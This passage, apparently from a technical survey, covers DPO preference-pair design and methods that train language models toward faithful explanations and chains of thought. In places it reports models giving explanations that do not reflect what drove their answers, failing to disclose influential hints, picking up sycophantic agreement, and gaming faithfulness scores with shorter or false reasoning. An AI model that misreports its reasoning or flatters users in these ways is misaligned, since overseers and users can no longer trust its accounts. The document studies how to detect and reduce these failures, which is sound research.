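Pairing the highest-scored explanation with the lowest-scored one gives a strong contrast, but it also favours explanations with large scoring errors. If five explanations are equally good and the scorer's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will exceed the lowest by 2.3 on average. With 32 explanations, the average gap grows to 4.1. In both cases the model has nothing to learn from the pair, because neither explanation is better.

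If real quality varies as much as the errors do, the label on a random pair is right 75% of the time. At the average best-to-worst gap among five explanations, it is right about 95% of the time. The order is more reliable at this gap, but the size of the gap isn't, because on average half of it is still error.

Pairing the highest-scored and lowest-scored explanations also widens the gap between them in any other trait that correlates with the score. If scores have a correlation of 0.3 with length, the preferred explanation in a random pair is longer by 0.34 standard deviations on average. This difference rises to 0.70 when the pair is the best and worst of five explanations, and to 1.24 when it is the best and worst of 32.

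DPO can greatly amplify a small, incidental difference between preferred and rejected responses. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model that normally wrote 5.9 bold headings per response. In every pair, the preferred response had three headings and the rejected one had two. After DPO, the model wrote 81 headings per response and turned nearly every word into a heading. When both responses in each pair had three headings, the trained model wrote 6.1. Similarly, if preferred explanations usually contain one more technical term than rejected ones, DPO could produce a model whose explanations consist almost entirely of technical terms.

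The problem is worst when one model writes all the preferred responses and another writes all the rejected ones. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, calculate how well a feature of the text then predicts the label. If the first model's responses have the feature with probability p_w and the second model's with probability p_l, a classifier that looks only at this feature finds the preferred response with an accuracy of

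½ + ½ · |p_w − p_l|

Suppose one model writes all the preferred explanations and another writes all the rejected ones. If the first uses "because" in 90% of its explanations and the second in 30%, the word alone identifies the preferred explanation 80% of the time. Collecting more pairs from the same two models doesn't fix this. A feature can also predict the label within each subject even when both models use it equally often overall. For example, suppose the dataset is split evenly between physics and history, and the first model uses bullet points in 80% of physics explanations and 20% of history explanations, while the second does the reverse. Bullet points then predict nothing across the whole dataset, but they predict the label 80% of the time within each subject.

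Curci and colleagues found large biases of this kind. When Qwen3-4B wrote the preferred responses and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected ones, the preferred response was longer in 82% of pairs, compared with 55% in a dataset of responses from many models, ranked by a judge. Pairs from OLMo 2 models had almost no length bias, but their preferred and rejected responses still differed in formatting. On mathematics questions, a simple classifier using 11 formatting features separated preferred from rejected responses with a score of 0.83 for one OLMo 2 pair and 1.00 for another pair of models, where 0.5 is guessing.

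The same classifier is a good check for step 5. The trainer fits it to length and formatting and tests it on unseen questions, as Curci and colleagues did. If it does much better than chance, the trainer can match the pairs on the feature responsible or choose different pairs. A result near chance rules out only the features the classifier used.

Sampling both explanations from the same model helps more than any filter. It makes p_w and p_l equal for every feature before selection, so the only remaining bias comes from the scorer.

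### Weak preferences, ties and wrong labels

The DPO loss depends on which explanation in a pair won, but not on how much it won by. The pair A over D, with a gap of 0.2, therefore has the same loss as the pair A over C, with a gap of 3.5, when their margins are equal.

Wrong labels have a stronger effect on the gradient as training goes on. Suppose the policy has learned from correct labels to favour explanations that mention electrons, and β · margin has reached 3 on those pairs. A similar pair with its label reversed is at −3, so its weight in the gradient is about twenty times that of a correctly labelled pair.

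DPO can work despite many scattered labelling errors. In one dataset, Geng and colleagues always labelled the larger model's response as preferred, and GPT-4o's labels matched 80.5% of theirs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average benchmark score of 62.9, compared with 63.4 for labels based on model size. Errors that all favour the same feature are more harmful, because the model learns to produce that feature.

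Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with an Offset*, use the size of the preference as well as its direction. Their loss for a pair is

−log σ(β · margin − Δ), with Δ = α · f(score of preferred − score of rejected)

Here f is any increasing function and α scales the offset Δ. Setting α to zero gives ordinary DPO. If α is 1 and f leaves the score difference unchanged, the offsets in the spoon example are 0.2 for A over D and 3.5 for A over C. The table shows the resulting weights.

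| β · margin | Ordinary DPO, either pair | A over D with offset | A over C with offset |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.550 | 0.971 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.142 | 0.818 |

When β · margin reaches 2, preferring A over D has little further effect on training, but preferring A over C still has a strong effect. The offset delays the shrinking of the weight but doesn't stop the margin from growing afterwards.

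Amini and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with GPT-2-large and plotted reward against KL divergence. The offset version produced all of the best trade-offs with 5,000 and 10,000 pairs, and 66% of them with 7,500. On summaries, where the offsets came from human ratings, it also beat human-written text more often than DPO did, averaged over sampling temperatures. The film-review test slightly favours the method because the same classifier set the offsets and measured success. Combining the offset with best-against-worst selection works badly when scores are noisy, because an explanation that readers overrate is more likely to enter a pair, and that pair then gets a large offset too.

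DPO has no label for a tie. Chen and colleagues point out that if readers choose each of two explanations half the time, the ideal policy keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model, so the best margin is zero. Training on a single arbitrary label pushes the margin away from zero.

In a translation experiment, a 7-billion-parameter model wrote 32 translations of each sentence, and an automatic metric scored them. The best and worst translations formed a clear pair, and the two with the closest scores formed a tied pair, with the slightly higher-scoring one labelled as preferred. Adding the tied pairs to ordinary DPO kept the policy closer to the reference model, but lowered translation quality at nearly every KL divergence from it. Discarding near ties, as most developers do, is therefore sensible under the ordinary loss.

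The alternative is a preference model with three outcomes. One that Chen and colleagues adopt, the Rao–Kupper model of 1967, assumes that a judge cannot perceive differences below a threshold a. With d standing for β · margin, it gives

- P(preferred wins) = σ(d − a)
- P(rejected wins) = σ(−d − a)
- P(tie) = (exp(2a) − 1) · σ(d − a) · σ(−d − a)

They set a to log 3, or about 1.10, so that two equally good responses tie half the time. At d = 0, the probabilities that A wins, D wins or they tie are 0.25, 0.25 and 0.5. At d = 2, they are 0.71, 0.04 and 0.25. If readers call A and D a tie, the loss on that pair rises from 0.69 at d = 0 to 1.40 at d = 2, so training pulls the margin back towards zero. Under ordinary DPO with A labelled as preferred, the loss would fall from 0.69 to 0.13 over the same range, so training would widen the margin.

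With this loss and a similar one, Chen and colleagues could add ties without the drop in quality. This is attractive for explanations of the same answer, because many of them will be near ties. But likelihood displacement can still occur, because a tie constrains only the ratio of A to D.

### Why on-policy pairs matter, and how fixed data go stale

On-policy pairs compare explanations that the policy is likely to write, so the labels cover mistakes it actually makes. Those mistakes change during training. The policy may stop writing "Spoons are usually steel" and start writing "Free electrons make steel shiny, so it conducts". If the pairs are fixed, no label covers the new mistake, and training keeps lowering the probability of a sentence that the policy almost never writes any more.

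Faithfulness labels can become outdated in a second way. Whether B is faithful depends on what produced the answer "steel", and training changes the weights that produced it, so a stored score may describe only the earlier model. This doesn't affect a physics teacher's judgement of A, or faithfulness scores in the arrangement that Admoni and colleagues tested, where the original model keeps answering and only a fine-tuned copy explains.

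The safety experiment by Xu and colleagues tested both better selection and fresh data. Each pair in their dataset had one label for helpfulness and one for safety. If both responses were safe, they chose the more helpful one as preferred, and otherwise the safer one. After SFT on the safe responses, DPO on all these pairs gave the 71.8% safety rate mentioned earlier. The table shows the effects of further changes. Helpfulness is measured relative to a published model, which scores zero.

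| Training after the same SFT | Safe responses | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | 71.8% | −1.62 |
| DPO, without pairs of two unsafe responses | 80.8% | 2.46 |
| DPO, also without pairs of two safe responses | 95.8% | −2.86 |
| Iterative DPO, round 1 | 86.7% | −3.22 |
| Iterative DPO, round 2 | 99.7% | −3.27 |
| Iterative DPO, round 4 | 99.9% | −2.96 |
| PPO | 99.6% | 4.47 |

Removing pairs in which both responses were unsafe improved both scores. Then removing pairs in which both were safe reduced helpfulness, because the model learned helpfulness from those pairs.

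For iterative DPO, Xu and colleagues sampled new responses from the model, labelled them with a learned reward model, trained on them, used the trained model as the new reference model, and repeated. Two rounds were enough to match PPO on safety, though not on helpfulness. The new responses also had a different labeller from the original ones, so the improvement can't be attributed solely to their being new.

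On dialogue, iterative DPO scored 0.678 on a separate reward model, between DPO on fixed pairs (0.611) and PPO (0.718). GPT-4 preferred PPO's response in 36% of comparisons with iterative DPO, and iterative DPO's in 28%.

The results on programming were much worse. For each problem, the model wrote five programs, which were labelled by running tests. If all five failed, a correct program from the dataset was used as the preferred response. The 34-billion-parameter model's success rate on introductory problems fell from 38.6% after SFT to 34.2% after iterative DPO. On the contest problems, it solved 3.2% after iterative DPO, which was better than DPO on fixed pairs but far below the 15.2% after SFT. The dataset programs may be part of the reason, because they made many of the pairs partly off-policy. Noisy labels can't explain the drop, since tests identify correct programs nearly perfectly.

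In 2025 experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO on fresh data performed about as well as GRPO, so the 2024 failures look like problems with a particular set-up. Neither group trained models to explain fixed answers, so it is still unclear how often a trainer should refresh pairs of explanations.

### Whether the preferred explanation must be good

The unsafe pairs in Xu and colleagues' experiment suggest that labelling a bad response "preferred" does harm. Geng and colleagues argue that it doesn't have to. Their delta learning hypothesis is that the difference in quality between two responses can be enough to improve a model, even if neither is better than what the model already writes.

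The model being trained was Tülu-3-8B-SFT, which had an average score of 57.2 on 11 benchmarks. For each prompt, Qwen 2.5 3B wrote the preferred response and Qwen 2.5 1.5B wrote the rejected one. The 3B model scores 57.5, about the same as the model being trained, and the 1.5B model scores 45.8.

| Source of the pairs | Average after DPO |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 63.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 61.1 |
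| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 59.3 |
| Original Tülu 3 data (stronger models, GPT-4o as judge) | 63.0 |

In the third row, the model improved by 2.1 points even though the preferred responses came from a model 11.4 points weaker. In a related test with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, SFT on weak preferred responses lowered its average from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 64.5.

Geng and colleagues prove a version of the hypothesis for logistic regression, which can be illustrated with arrows. Suppose the truth points along (1, 0), the student along (0.8, 0.6), a teacher weaker than the student along (0.6, 0.8) and a still weaker teacher along (0.28, 0.96). Adding the better teacher's arrow to the student's, which resembles SFT, turns the student away from the truth, and the cosine of the angle between them falls from 0.80 to 0.71. Subtracting the weaker teacher's arrow from the better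 one's gives (0.32, −0.16), and adding this difference to the student's original arrow raises the cosine to 0.93. The difference points roughly the right way because the teachers share much of their error, which cancels in the subtraction. This can fail if the remaining error reinforces the student's own mistakes, but the proof shows that such failures are rare when there are many dimensions.

A larger difference in quality between the preferred and rejected responses helps up to a point. Geng and colleagues built 21 datasets from every pairing of seven Qwen 2.5 models, with GPT-4o rating the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved until the average gap in ratings reached about 0.55, then levelled off. Training on two of the datasets made the model worse. In both, the 72-billion-parameter model wrote the preferred responses and a 14- or 32-billion-parameter model wrote the rejected ones.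 The log-probabilities of both preferred and rejected responses fell during training, and the researchers suspect that DPO was lowering the probability of responses better than the model's own.

The Olmo 3 team used the idea for a reasoning model. They took 200,000 prompts, with preferred responses from Qwen3 32B and rejected ones from Qwen3 0.6B, both including their reasoning. They filtered only the preferred responses, because a faulty rejected response may provide a useful contrast. A 7-billion-parameter checkpoint averaged 70.3 before this stage. More SFT on the preferred responses lowered the average to 64.5, whereas DPO raised it to 72.9. The gain persisted after reinforcement learning, when the average was 74.1 with DPO and 71.9 without it, in single runs.

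This result shows that DPO can work with off-policy pairs, and that training on the contrast between preferred and rejected responses can help even when imitating the preferred ones hurts. The preferred responses came from Qwen3 32B, which scores 83.2 on the same benchmarks, far above the model in training, so the result doesn't test weak preferred responses.

*What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) reaches a different conclusion. Results rose on every benchmark as the preferred response got better while the rejected one was held at the lowest quality. Changing the rejected response had no consistent effect when the preferred one was held at the highest quality. The first result also fits delta learning, because a better preferred response widens the quality gap. The second is harder to reconcile with delta learning, unless most of the gaps were already past the point where gains level off.

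Curci and colleagues present the most serious challenge to building pairs from two fixed models. They trained six models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on the same prompts with different pairs. Pairs drawn from many models and ranked by a judge improved all six on average. When Qwen3-4B always supplied the preferred response and Qwen3-0.6B the rejected one, three models got worse and the other three gained little or nothing. A seventh model, OLMo 2 1B, gained 4.8 points from the judged pairs and lost 0.1 on average from fixed pairs of models. During training, the models learned to rank the fixed pairs far more accurately than the judged ones, which suggests that they were learning to recognise which model wrote each response.

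Drawing responses from nine models without a judge helped three of four models, but made up only part of the difference. Geng and colleagues had matched the results of judged data on the larger OLMo 2 7B, so delta learning evidently works in some set-ups and not in others. The developers of Olmo 3 combined both kinds of pairs for their non-reasoning models and report that the gains added up. Fixed pairs may also pass on unwanted traits of the models that wrote them. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026), whose tests include delta-learning pairs, reports this for the habit of agreeing with the user.

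When the goal is correct explanations, the preferred one can be mediocre as long as it is clearly better than the rejected one and the pairs don't all come from the same two models. Faithfulness further limits the use of pairs from another model, because the trainer has to score that model's explanations against the policy that gave the answer. If both shine and weight led to the answer, "Steel is shiny" is an incomplete explanation, but by the logic of delta learning, preferring it to "Spoons are usually steel" could still move the policy in the right direction.

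## Training on pairs ranked by faithfulness

Labelling preference pairs for faithfulness requires a test on the model itself. Admoni and colleagues compared the words in the question that influence an answer with those that influence its explanation. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) damaged a model's reasoning, or made the model unlearn parts of it, and measured the effect on the answer. In both studies, DPO usually raised the score used to rank the pairs, but mostly by small amounts.

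### Comparing the words behind the answer and the explanation

An attribution method scores each word of a prompt by its influence on a particular output. Admoni and colleagues mainly used LIME, which blanks out random sets of words 500 times and records how the log-probability of the output changes. It then fits a linear formula to the results and uses each word's coefficient as its score. They ran LIME once for the model's answer and once for each of its five explanations, always measuring the influence of words in the prompt.

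The faithfulness score compares two rankings of these words, one for the answer and one for the explanation. In the spoon example, the rankings might be:

| Word in the question | Rank for the answer "steel" | Rank for explanation A | Rank for explanation C |
|---|---|---|---|
| steel | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| conducts | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| electricity | 3 | 1 | 5 |
| wooden | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| spoon | 5 | 5 | 1 |

Spearman rank correlation measures the agreement between two rankings of m words:

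ρ = 1 − 6 · (sum of squared differences in rank) / [m(m² − 1)]

For A ("Electrons move freely in metals"), the squared differences add up to 8, so ρ is 1 − 48/120, or 0.6. For C ("Spoons are usually steel"), they add up to 26, so ρ is −0.3. A would therefore be the preferred explanation in this pair. Admoni and colleagues multiply the scores by 100, giving 60 and −30.

The score does not reflect what the explanation claims. The sentence "The word 'steel' had no influence on my answer" could depend heavily on the word "steel" and get a high score.

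They chose Spearman correlation because it separated the five explanations better than cosine similarity, which also takes the size of each importance into account. On ECQA, a set of commonsense questions, the best and worst of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model's five explanations differed on average by 27 points in Spearman correlation but only 1 point in cosine similarity. However, noise can also produce a wide spread. If five explanations each ranked 50 words at random, the best would beat the worst by about 33 points on average.

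Comparing LIME with a second attribution method, layer integrated gradients (LIG), gives more reason for doubt. LIG moves from a blank prompt to the real one in 25 steps and adds up how sensitive the output is to each word along the way. On about 10,900 ECQA questions, LIME and LIG chose the same best explanation about 20% of the time, and their top threes overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would agree just as often, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. Switching from LIME to LIG therefore means training on practically unrelated labels.

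### What training on these scores changed

Admoni and colleagues paired the highest-scoring of the five explanations with the lowest-scoring and trained a separate model for each dataset and attribution method. The table gives average Spearman scores on test questions from the same dataset. In the middle column, the original model answers the questions and the trained copy only writes the explanations.

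| Model, dataset and method | Original answers and explains | Original answers, trained explains | Trained answers and explains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, ECQA, LIME | 18.22 | 20.22 | 20.58 |
| Llama 8B, ARC-Easy, LIME | 12.01 | 15.01 | 14.88 |
| Llama 3B, ECQA, LIME | 22.52 | 22.65 | 24.71 |
| Llama 3B, ARC-Easy, LIME | 20.72 | 21.53 | 23.16 |
| Llama 8B, ECQA, LIG | 42.52 | 42.65 | 43.66 |
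| Llama 8B, ARC-Easy, LIG | 45.55 | 46.76 | 47.09 |
| Llama 3B, ECQA, LIG | 36.72 | 37.17 | 41.90 |
| Llama 3B, ARC-Easy, LIG | 43.15 | 44.02 | 46.24 |

When the trained model did both jobs, the score rose in all eight rows, by between 1.1 and 5.2 points out of a maximum of 100. The labels therefore carry some signal, since pure noise was very unlikely to produce gains on new questions every time.

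The percentages in the paper make some of these gains look much larger. On ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, the average score of the 8B model's worst explanation rose from −1.90 to 1.76. Admoni and colleagues report this as a 92.6% improvement, which appears to be 1.76 divided by 1.90. A percentage change from a negative starting point has no useful meaning, and the worst explanations had almost no correlation with the answer both before and after training.

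The small gains are unsurprising because β was between 5.1 and 8.8, compared with the usual 0.1. Under the ordinary DPO loss with a β of 5.13, a pair's weight drops to about a tenth of its starting value once the preferred explanation is 1.8 times as likely, relative to the rejected one, as it was at the start of training. Selecting explanations without any training raises scores more, at least on this measure. The best of five explanations from the untrained 8B model averages 31.30 on ECQA, well above the trained model's 20.58. Noise inflates the score of any explanation chosen for its high score, and choosing one requires six LIME runs per question, but selection is an obvious alternative for anyone with enough compute.

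The gains mostly carried over to new datasets when the trained model both answered the questions and explained its answers. After training on ECQA, for example, the 8B model's faithfulness score on CODAH, another commonsense test, rose from 19.46 to 21.58. When the original model answered and the trained one explained, the score fell to 18.30. Accuracy changed by about a point at most on the datasets used for training but fell from 81.3% to 77.7% on CODAH, so the paper's claim that training doesn't reduce accuracy is weaker for new questions.

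The gains did not carry over to the other attribution method. When Admoni and colleagues trained models on LIG scores for ECQA and tested them on it with LIME, the 8B model went from 17.68 to 17.73 and the 3B model from 19.36 to 19.23. They conclude that each method measures a different kind of importance. They also argue that training did not simply exploit quirks of one method, because cosine similarity improved even though they did not train on it. But cosine similarity uses the same LIME or LIG values as the Spearman score. For the 8B model on ECQA with LIME, cosine similarity rose from 8.05 to 9.72 when the trained model both answered and explained, but only to 8.10 when the original model answered.

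It is also unclear whether the method works outside the Llama family. With Qwen2.5 7B on ECQA, the average score of the worst explanation rose from 10.83 to 10.87 and that of the best from 36.98 to 37.02, while the median fell from 24.16 to 23.24. These results are more naturally read as no effect than as the same pattern on a smaller scale, which is how Admoni and colleagues describe them.

All the tests used multiple-choice questions, which have a short, definite answer whose probability is easy to measure. The explanations remained plausible after training. Three graduate students rated 80 explanations on a scale from 1 to 3, and the averages were 2.92 for the original models and 2.88 for the trained ones.

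### Damaging the reasoning, or making the model unlearn it

Sun and colleagues worked with chains of thought rather than post-hoc explanations. Their framework, FaithMATE, samples 40 chains of thought for each question, scores them and pairs the highest-scoring chain with the lowest. They used it with Gemma3-4B, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on two multiple-choice datasets. OpenBookQA contains science questions, each with a relevant fact, and LogiQA contains logic puzzles.

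Four of the scores come from corrupting the reasoning and measuring how far the probability of the original answer drops:

- **Early Answering** removes a third of the reasoning and asks for the answer.
- **Filler Token** replaces the reasoning with dots.
- **Adding Mistake** uses a helper model to replace one word with its opposite.
- **Paraphrasing** uses a helper model to reword the reasoning without changing its meaning.

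If the probability of "steel" is 0.95 after the full reasoning and 0.60 after two thirds of it, the Early Answering score is 0.35. A large drop counts as faithful in the first three tests because it means the answer depended on the reasoning. In the Paraphrasing test, the answer should stay the same.

The fifth score comes from unlearning. The experimenters split the reasoning into steps and briefly train the model to make the main words of one step unlikely, using a loss that resembles DPO with only a rejected response. A KL penalty on other text limits the side effects. They then ask the question again. The score is the share of steps whose unlearning changes the answer. For example, if unlearning "metals have free electrons" changes the answer from "steel" to "wood", that step counts towards the score. This test takes about 20 minutes per question on one A100 processor, compared with 0.04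 seconds for Early Answering and about 4 seconds for Adding Mistake. A sixth score, CC-SHAP, compares the words that influence the answer with those that influence the reasoning, much like the method of Admoni and colleagues. It takes 5 minutes per question, and Sun and colleagues used it only for evaluation.

DPO raised the score it was trained on in 29 of 30 combinations of model, dataset and score. Other scores improved less reliably. When the pairs came from one corruption test, the other three corruption scores improved in 96 of 144 cases (67%).

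The clearest conflict is between Adding Mistake and Paraphrasing. Training on Adding Mistake lowered the Paraphrasing score in 8 of 12 cases, including all six on OpenBookQA. A model that follows its reasoning closely should react when "freely" becomes "rigidly" and ignore a change from "freely" to "without hindrance". A model that has just become more sensitive to any change in its reasoning will do better on Adding Mistake and worse on Paraphrasing. Sun and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. They also tried merging models trained on different scores by adding together their weight changes. For Llama on OpenBookQA, merging the Early Answering and Filler Token models raised the Early Answering score from 0.12 to 0.38, but the Paraphrasing score fell below the untrained model's.

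They recommend the unlearning score as the best training target because its gains carry over to other scores more consistently. Training on it improved the corruption scores and CC-SHAP in 47 of 55 cases (85%), while training on corruption scores improved the unlearning score in 40 of 48 (83%). These rates are almost the same. The 55 cases also exclude a Llama model trained with SFT on LogiQA, for which four of the five other scores fell. Including it lowers the first rate to 80% (48 of 60). Individual scores can also clearly worsen. When Gemma was trained with DPO on Early Answering pairs from LogiQA, its unlearning score fell by 0.066 (95% interval −0.090 to −0.035). The interval accounts for the choice of test questions but not for variation between training runs.

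### Whether the rejected explanation is what helps

Both groups also trained models with SFT on the preferred explanations alone and concluded that the contrast with the rejected ones is essential. Admoni and colleagues' evidence looks strong. On ECQA, with the 8B model and LIME, SFT lowered the average score from 18.22 to 10.68, while DPO raised it to 20.58. When the original model answered, the scores were 11.42 after SFT and 20.22 after DPO.

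The preferred explanations were the model's own samples, so most of their wording could just as easily have appeared in the rejected ones. SFT reinforces all of it, whereas in DPO much of the shared wording cancels out.

But DPO also had an unusually high β, which kept the model close to the original, whereas SFT had no penalty for moving away and a somewhat higher learning rate. The drop after SFT could therefore come from ten passes of training without a penalty, whatever the explanations were. SFT on the lowest-scoring explanations would help to test this. If the score fell just as far, the drop would be weak evidence for the value of contrast. SFT with a KL penalty would be another useful comparison, but the paper reports neither experiment.

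Sun and colleagues found a smaller difference, with an average gain of 0.020 for DPO and 0.013 for SFT. The figures below break down their published results by score to show where the difference comes from. Each is the average change over 30 training runs, including runs that targeted a different score.

| Score | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Early Answering | 0.016 | 0.024 |
| Filler Token | 0.021 | 0.020 |
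| Adding Mistake | −0.012 | 0.041 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.004 | 0.000 |
| Unlearning | 0.037 | 0.014 |
| Average | 0.013 | 0.020 |

DPO's lead depends entirely on Adding Mistake. Without it, SFT averages 0.019 and DPO 0.015. On the score that each run targeted, DPO wins all six comparisons for Adding Mistake, and each method wins 12 of the other 24. For Llama on OpenBookQA, for instance, training on Early Answering raised that score by 0.050 with SFT and 0.027 with DPO. Rejected chains of thought evidently help make a model more sensitive to mistakes in its reasoning, but these results don't support the broader claim that they are needed for faithfulness.

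SFT can also work well when the target explanations are better than anything the model would normally write. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025), in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, built such targets for three classification tasks. They masked the words of a text one at a time to find which one lowered the probability of the model's label the most. If masking "hate" in "I hate waking up early" had the largest effect on the label "negative", "hate" became the target explanation. In a second style of explanation, the model had to mask that word in the sentence, and in a third, it had to replace the word with one that would reverse the label.

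Doi and colleagues trained Tulu-2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters on 50,000 of these explanations, mixed with 10,000 ordinary instructions. An explanation counted as faithful if editing the text accordingly changed the model's label. On social media posts, the share of faithful one-word explanations from the 7B model rose from 12.0% to 30.0%. Across all 18 combinations of model, task and explanation style, the share rose in 15 and fell in three. Training on the correct labels for the tasks did not have this effect, so extra practice on the tasks cannot explain it. The model also improved at explanation styles it had not been trained on. For example, after learning to name the decisive word, it was better at replacing that word to reverse the label.

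So the rejected explanation is not necessary. But these targets were single words or one-word edits, and the search for the most influential word supplied all the information that training needed. A 400-token explanation from Admoni and colleagues' data may be more faithful because of a few words that no one has identified. Contrast probably helps when the good examples are only slightly better than the bad ones and share most of their wording, which fits the results on delta learning. It probably matters less when a trainer can write the faithful explanation directly.

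### Rewarding a model for disclosing an influence

Reinforcement learning can use a faithfulness test without turning it into preference pairs. In *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026) insert text into a question and compare the model's answers with and without it. For example, a model asked why Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report might answer "to be helpful", but answer "to take credit" when the question says that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. The explanation of the new answer should then mention the word "secretly". If the answer had stayed the same, the explanation should not mention it.

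The reward is 1 if the explanation mentions an insertion that changed the answer or omits one that didn't, and 0 otherwise. Cheah and colleagues optimised it with GRPO, sampling 16 explanations for each prompt and updating the model only on the explanations. They balanced the data so that half of the insertions changed the answer, because otherwise a model could get high rewards by never mentioning insertions.

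The measure of success was the correlation, over a whole dataset, between an insertion's influence on the model's answer and its mention in the explanation. Before training, this correlation was close to zero. When the insertion was a hint such as "My teacher believes the answer is A", training raised it to 0.664 for Llama3.1-8B and 0.607 for Qwen3-8B. If the model mentions half of the insertions, a correlation of 0.664 means that influence and mention match in 83% of cases. When the insertion was a single random word, the correlation after training was 0.536 for Llama and 0.404 for Qwen. The improvement carried over to new datasets but barely to new kinds of insertion. Llama trained on random words reached 0.178 on hints, but Llama trained on hints showed no similar effect on random words, and Qwen showed none in either direction.

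Cheah and colleagues also trained an SFT model, but it doesn't test the value of rejected explanations. They trained it to answer "yes" or "no" when asked whether an insertion had changed its answer. It learned to do this fairly well but still failed to mention the insertion in its explanations. (The paper gives the same 0.664 and 0.607 for this yes-or-no test with hints, which may be an error.) Recognising an influence and disclosing it therefore seem to require separate training.

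Cheah and colleagues argue that reinforcement learning suits faithfulness better than fixed preference pairs because the right label depends on the model's current behaviour. The argument is good in principle, but in their own experiment the labels for which insertions were influential came from the model before training, so they could become outdated just as preference pairs can.

These numbers can't be used to rank the methods because they measure different things: agreement between word rankings (20.58), the drop in the probability of an answer (0.05), the share of labels changed by an edit (30%) and a correlation (0.664). The training data differ just as much, from free-form explanations of up to 400 tokens to single words. A fair comparison would train the same model on the same questions with each method, then score the results on a measure that none of the methods optimises.

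### Why a higher score need not mean a more faithful explanation

No one has a set of known faithful explanations to check these scores against. A trainer can look up the answer to a physics question, but not the reason a model of 8 billion parameters chose "steel". Researchers can compare the scores with each other, but they can't tell which is wrong when two disagree, and two that agree may share a flaw. Sun and colleagues say explicitly that they test how far the scores agree under training and don't verify that any of them is valid.

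A low Early Answering score doesn't always mean that a model's reasoning is unfaithful. Before training, Llama scored 0.12 on OpenBookQA and 0.71 on LogiQA, but this gap probably overstates the difference in faithfulness. OpenBookQA's science questions are easy because they come with a helpful fact. The model can often answer them without writing out its reasoning, so cutting the reasoning short makes little difference to its answers. The written steps might still accurately describe how the model reached them.

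Scores can also be high for reasons unrelated to honesty. Sun and colleagues read the Qwen chains of thought whose scores had risen most after DPO. Eight had improved a lot on Adding Mistake but on no other corruption test. Their argument was essentially the same, but their average length had fallen from 899 to 730 characters, and a single wrong word matters more in a shorter text. In another example, about a car with wet brake pads, the trained model claimed that water acts as a bonding agent and increases friction, and its Early Answering score rose from 0.19 to 0.92. The new reasoning supported the answer better, but it was false, and the score does not show whether the model had relied on that claim.

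Training can also change the answers, so a higher score may mean that an explanation describes the model better or that the model has changed to fit the explanation. In the first table of results, the trained 3B model gained 5.18 points on ECQA with LIG when it both answered and explained. When the answers came from the original model, which the explanations were supposed to describe, the gain was only 0.45. The 8B model with LIME kept most of its gain under the same change, so its result is better evidence that the explanations themselves improved.

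The other experiments have the same problem. DPO on Early Answering pairs raised Qwen's accuracy on OpenBookQA from 79% to 99%, so the model was answering many questions differently. Doi and colleagues' training of the 13B model to name influential words lowered its accuracy on news topics from 81.5% to 59.7%, although they consider the accuracy of their trained models well preserved. The share of faithful explanations on that task rose from 18.5% to 28.1%. When a model is less confident in its label, masking a word changes the label more easily, and that alone makes its explanations look more faithful under this test. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge that their trained model's answers may have drifted towards the old labels.

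A change in the answers isn't always bad. If a model starts to rely on free electrons and its explanations mention them, the explanations are correct and faithful, but faithful only to the new model. If the goal is to explain the original model, that model must keep giving the answers, and the trained copy should be judged only on how well it explains them.

### Whether an explanation helps predict the model

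An explanation that gives the real reason for an answer should help people predict the model's answers to similar questions. In the spoon example, someone who reads B ("Steel is shiny and heavy") will expect the model to answer a question about graphite incorrectly, and someone who reads A will not. Asking the model about graphite shows which explanation was more useful for predicting its answer.

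Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, turned this idea into a score. An observer, itself a language model, sees a question, the answer to it and a similar question. It predicts the answer to the similar question once without the explanation and once with it. The normalised simulatability gain is

(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

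If an observer is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%, meaning the explanations removed 30% of its errors. A negative gain means the observer made more errors with the explanations.

The study tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will leave. Each pair came from real records that differed in at most two features, which avoids the odd sentences that random word insertions can produce. Five models served as observers. Explanations helped in every case, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy. A model's own explanations were also more useful than those of other models that had given the same answer, even stronger ones. This suggests that a model's explanations contain some information about it that other models lack.

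Between 5% and 15% of explanations, depending on the model, led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car hit four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, it swerved.

Unlike attribution and corruption scores, this test checks the content of an explanation. A sentence that depends on the right words but makes a false claim about the model won't help an observer predict the model's answers. The test also measures something users want from an explanation. It is not a ground truth, though, because someone who knows physics could use A to predict many answers of a model that is usually right about conduction, even if the model reaches those answers in some other way. The result also depends on which similar questions the test includes.

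Mayne and colleagues tested existing models with this score and did not train any on it, and none of the training experiments used it for evaluation. It would be a natural test for a DPO-trained explainer. The original model would answer all the questions, and observers would predict its answers using either its own explanations or the trained copy's. Since the answers are the same in both conditions, any improvement in the predictions could come only from the explanations.

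## Training on pairs ranked by readers and judges

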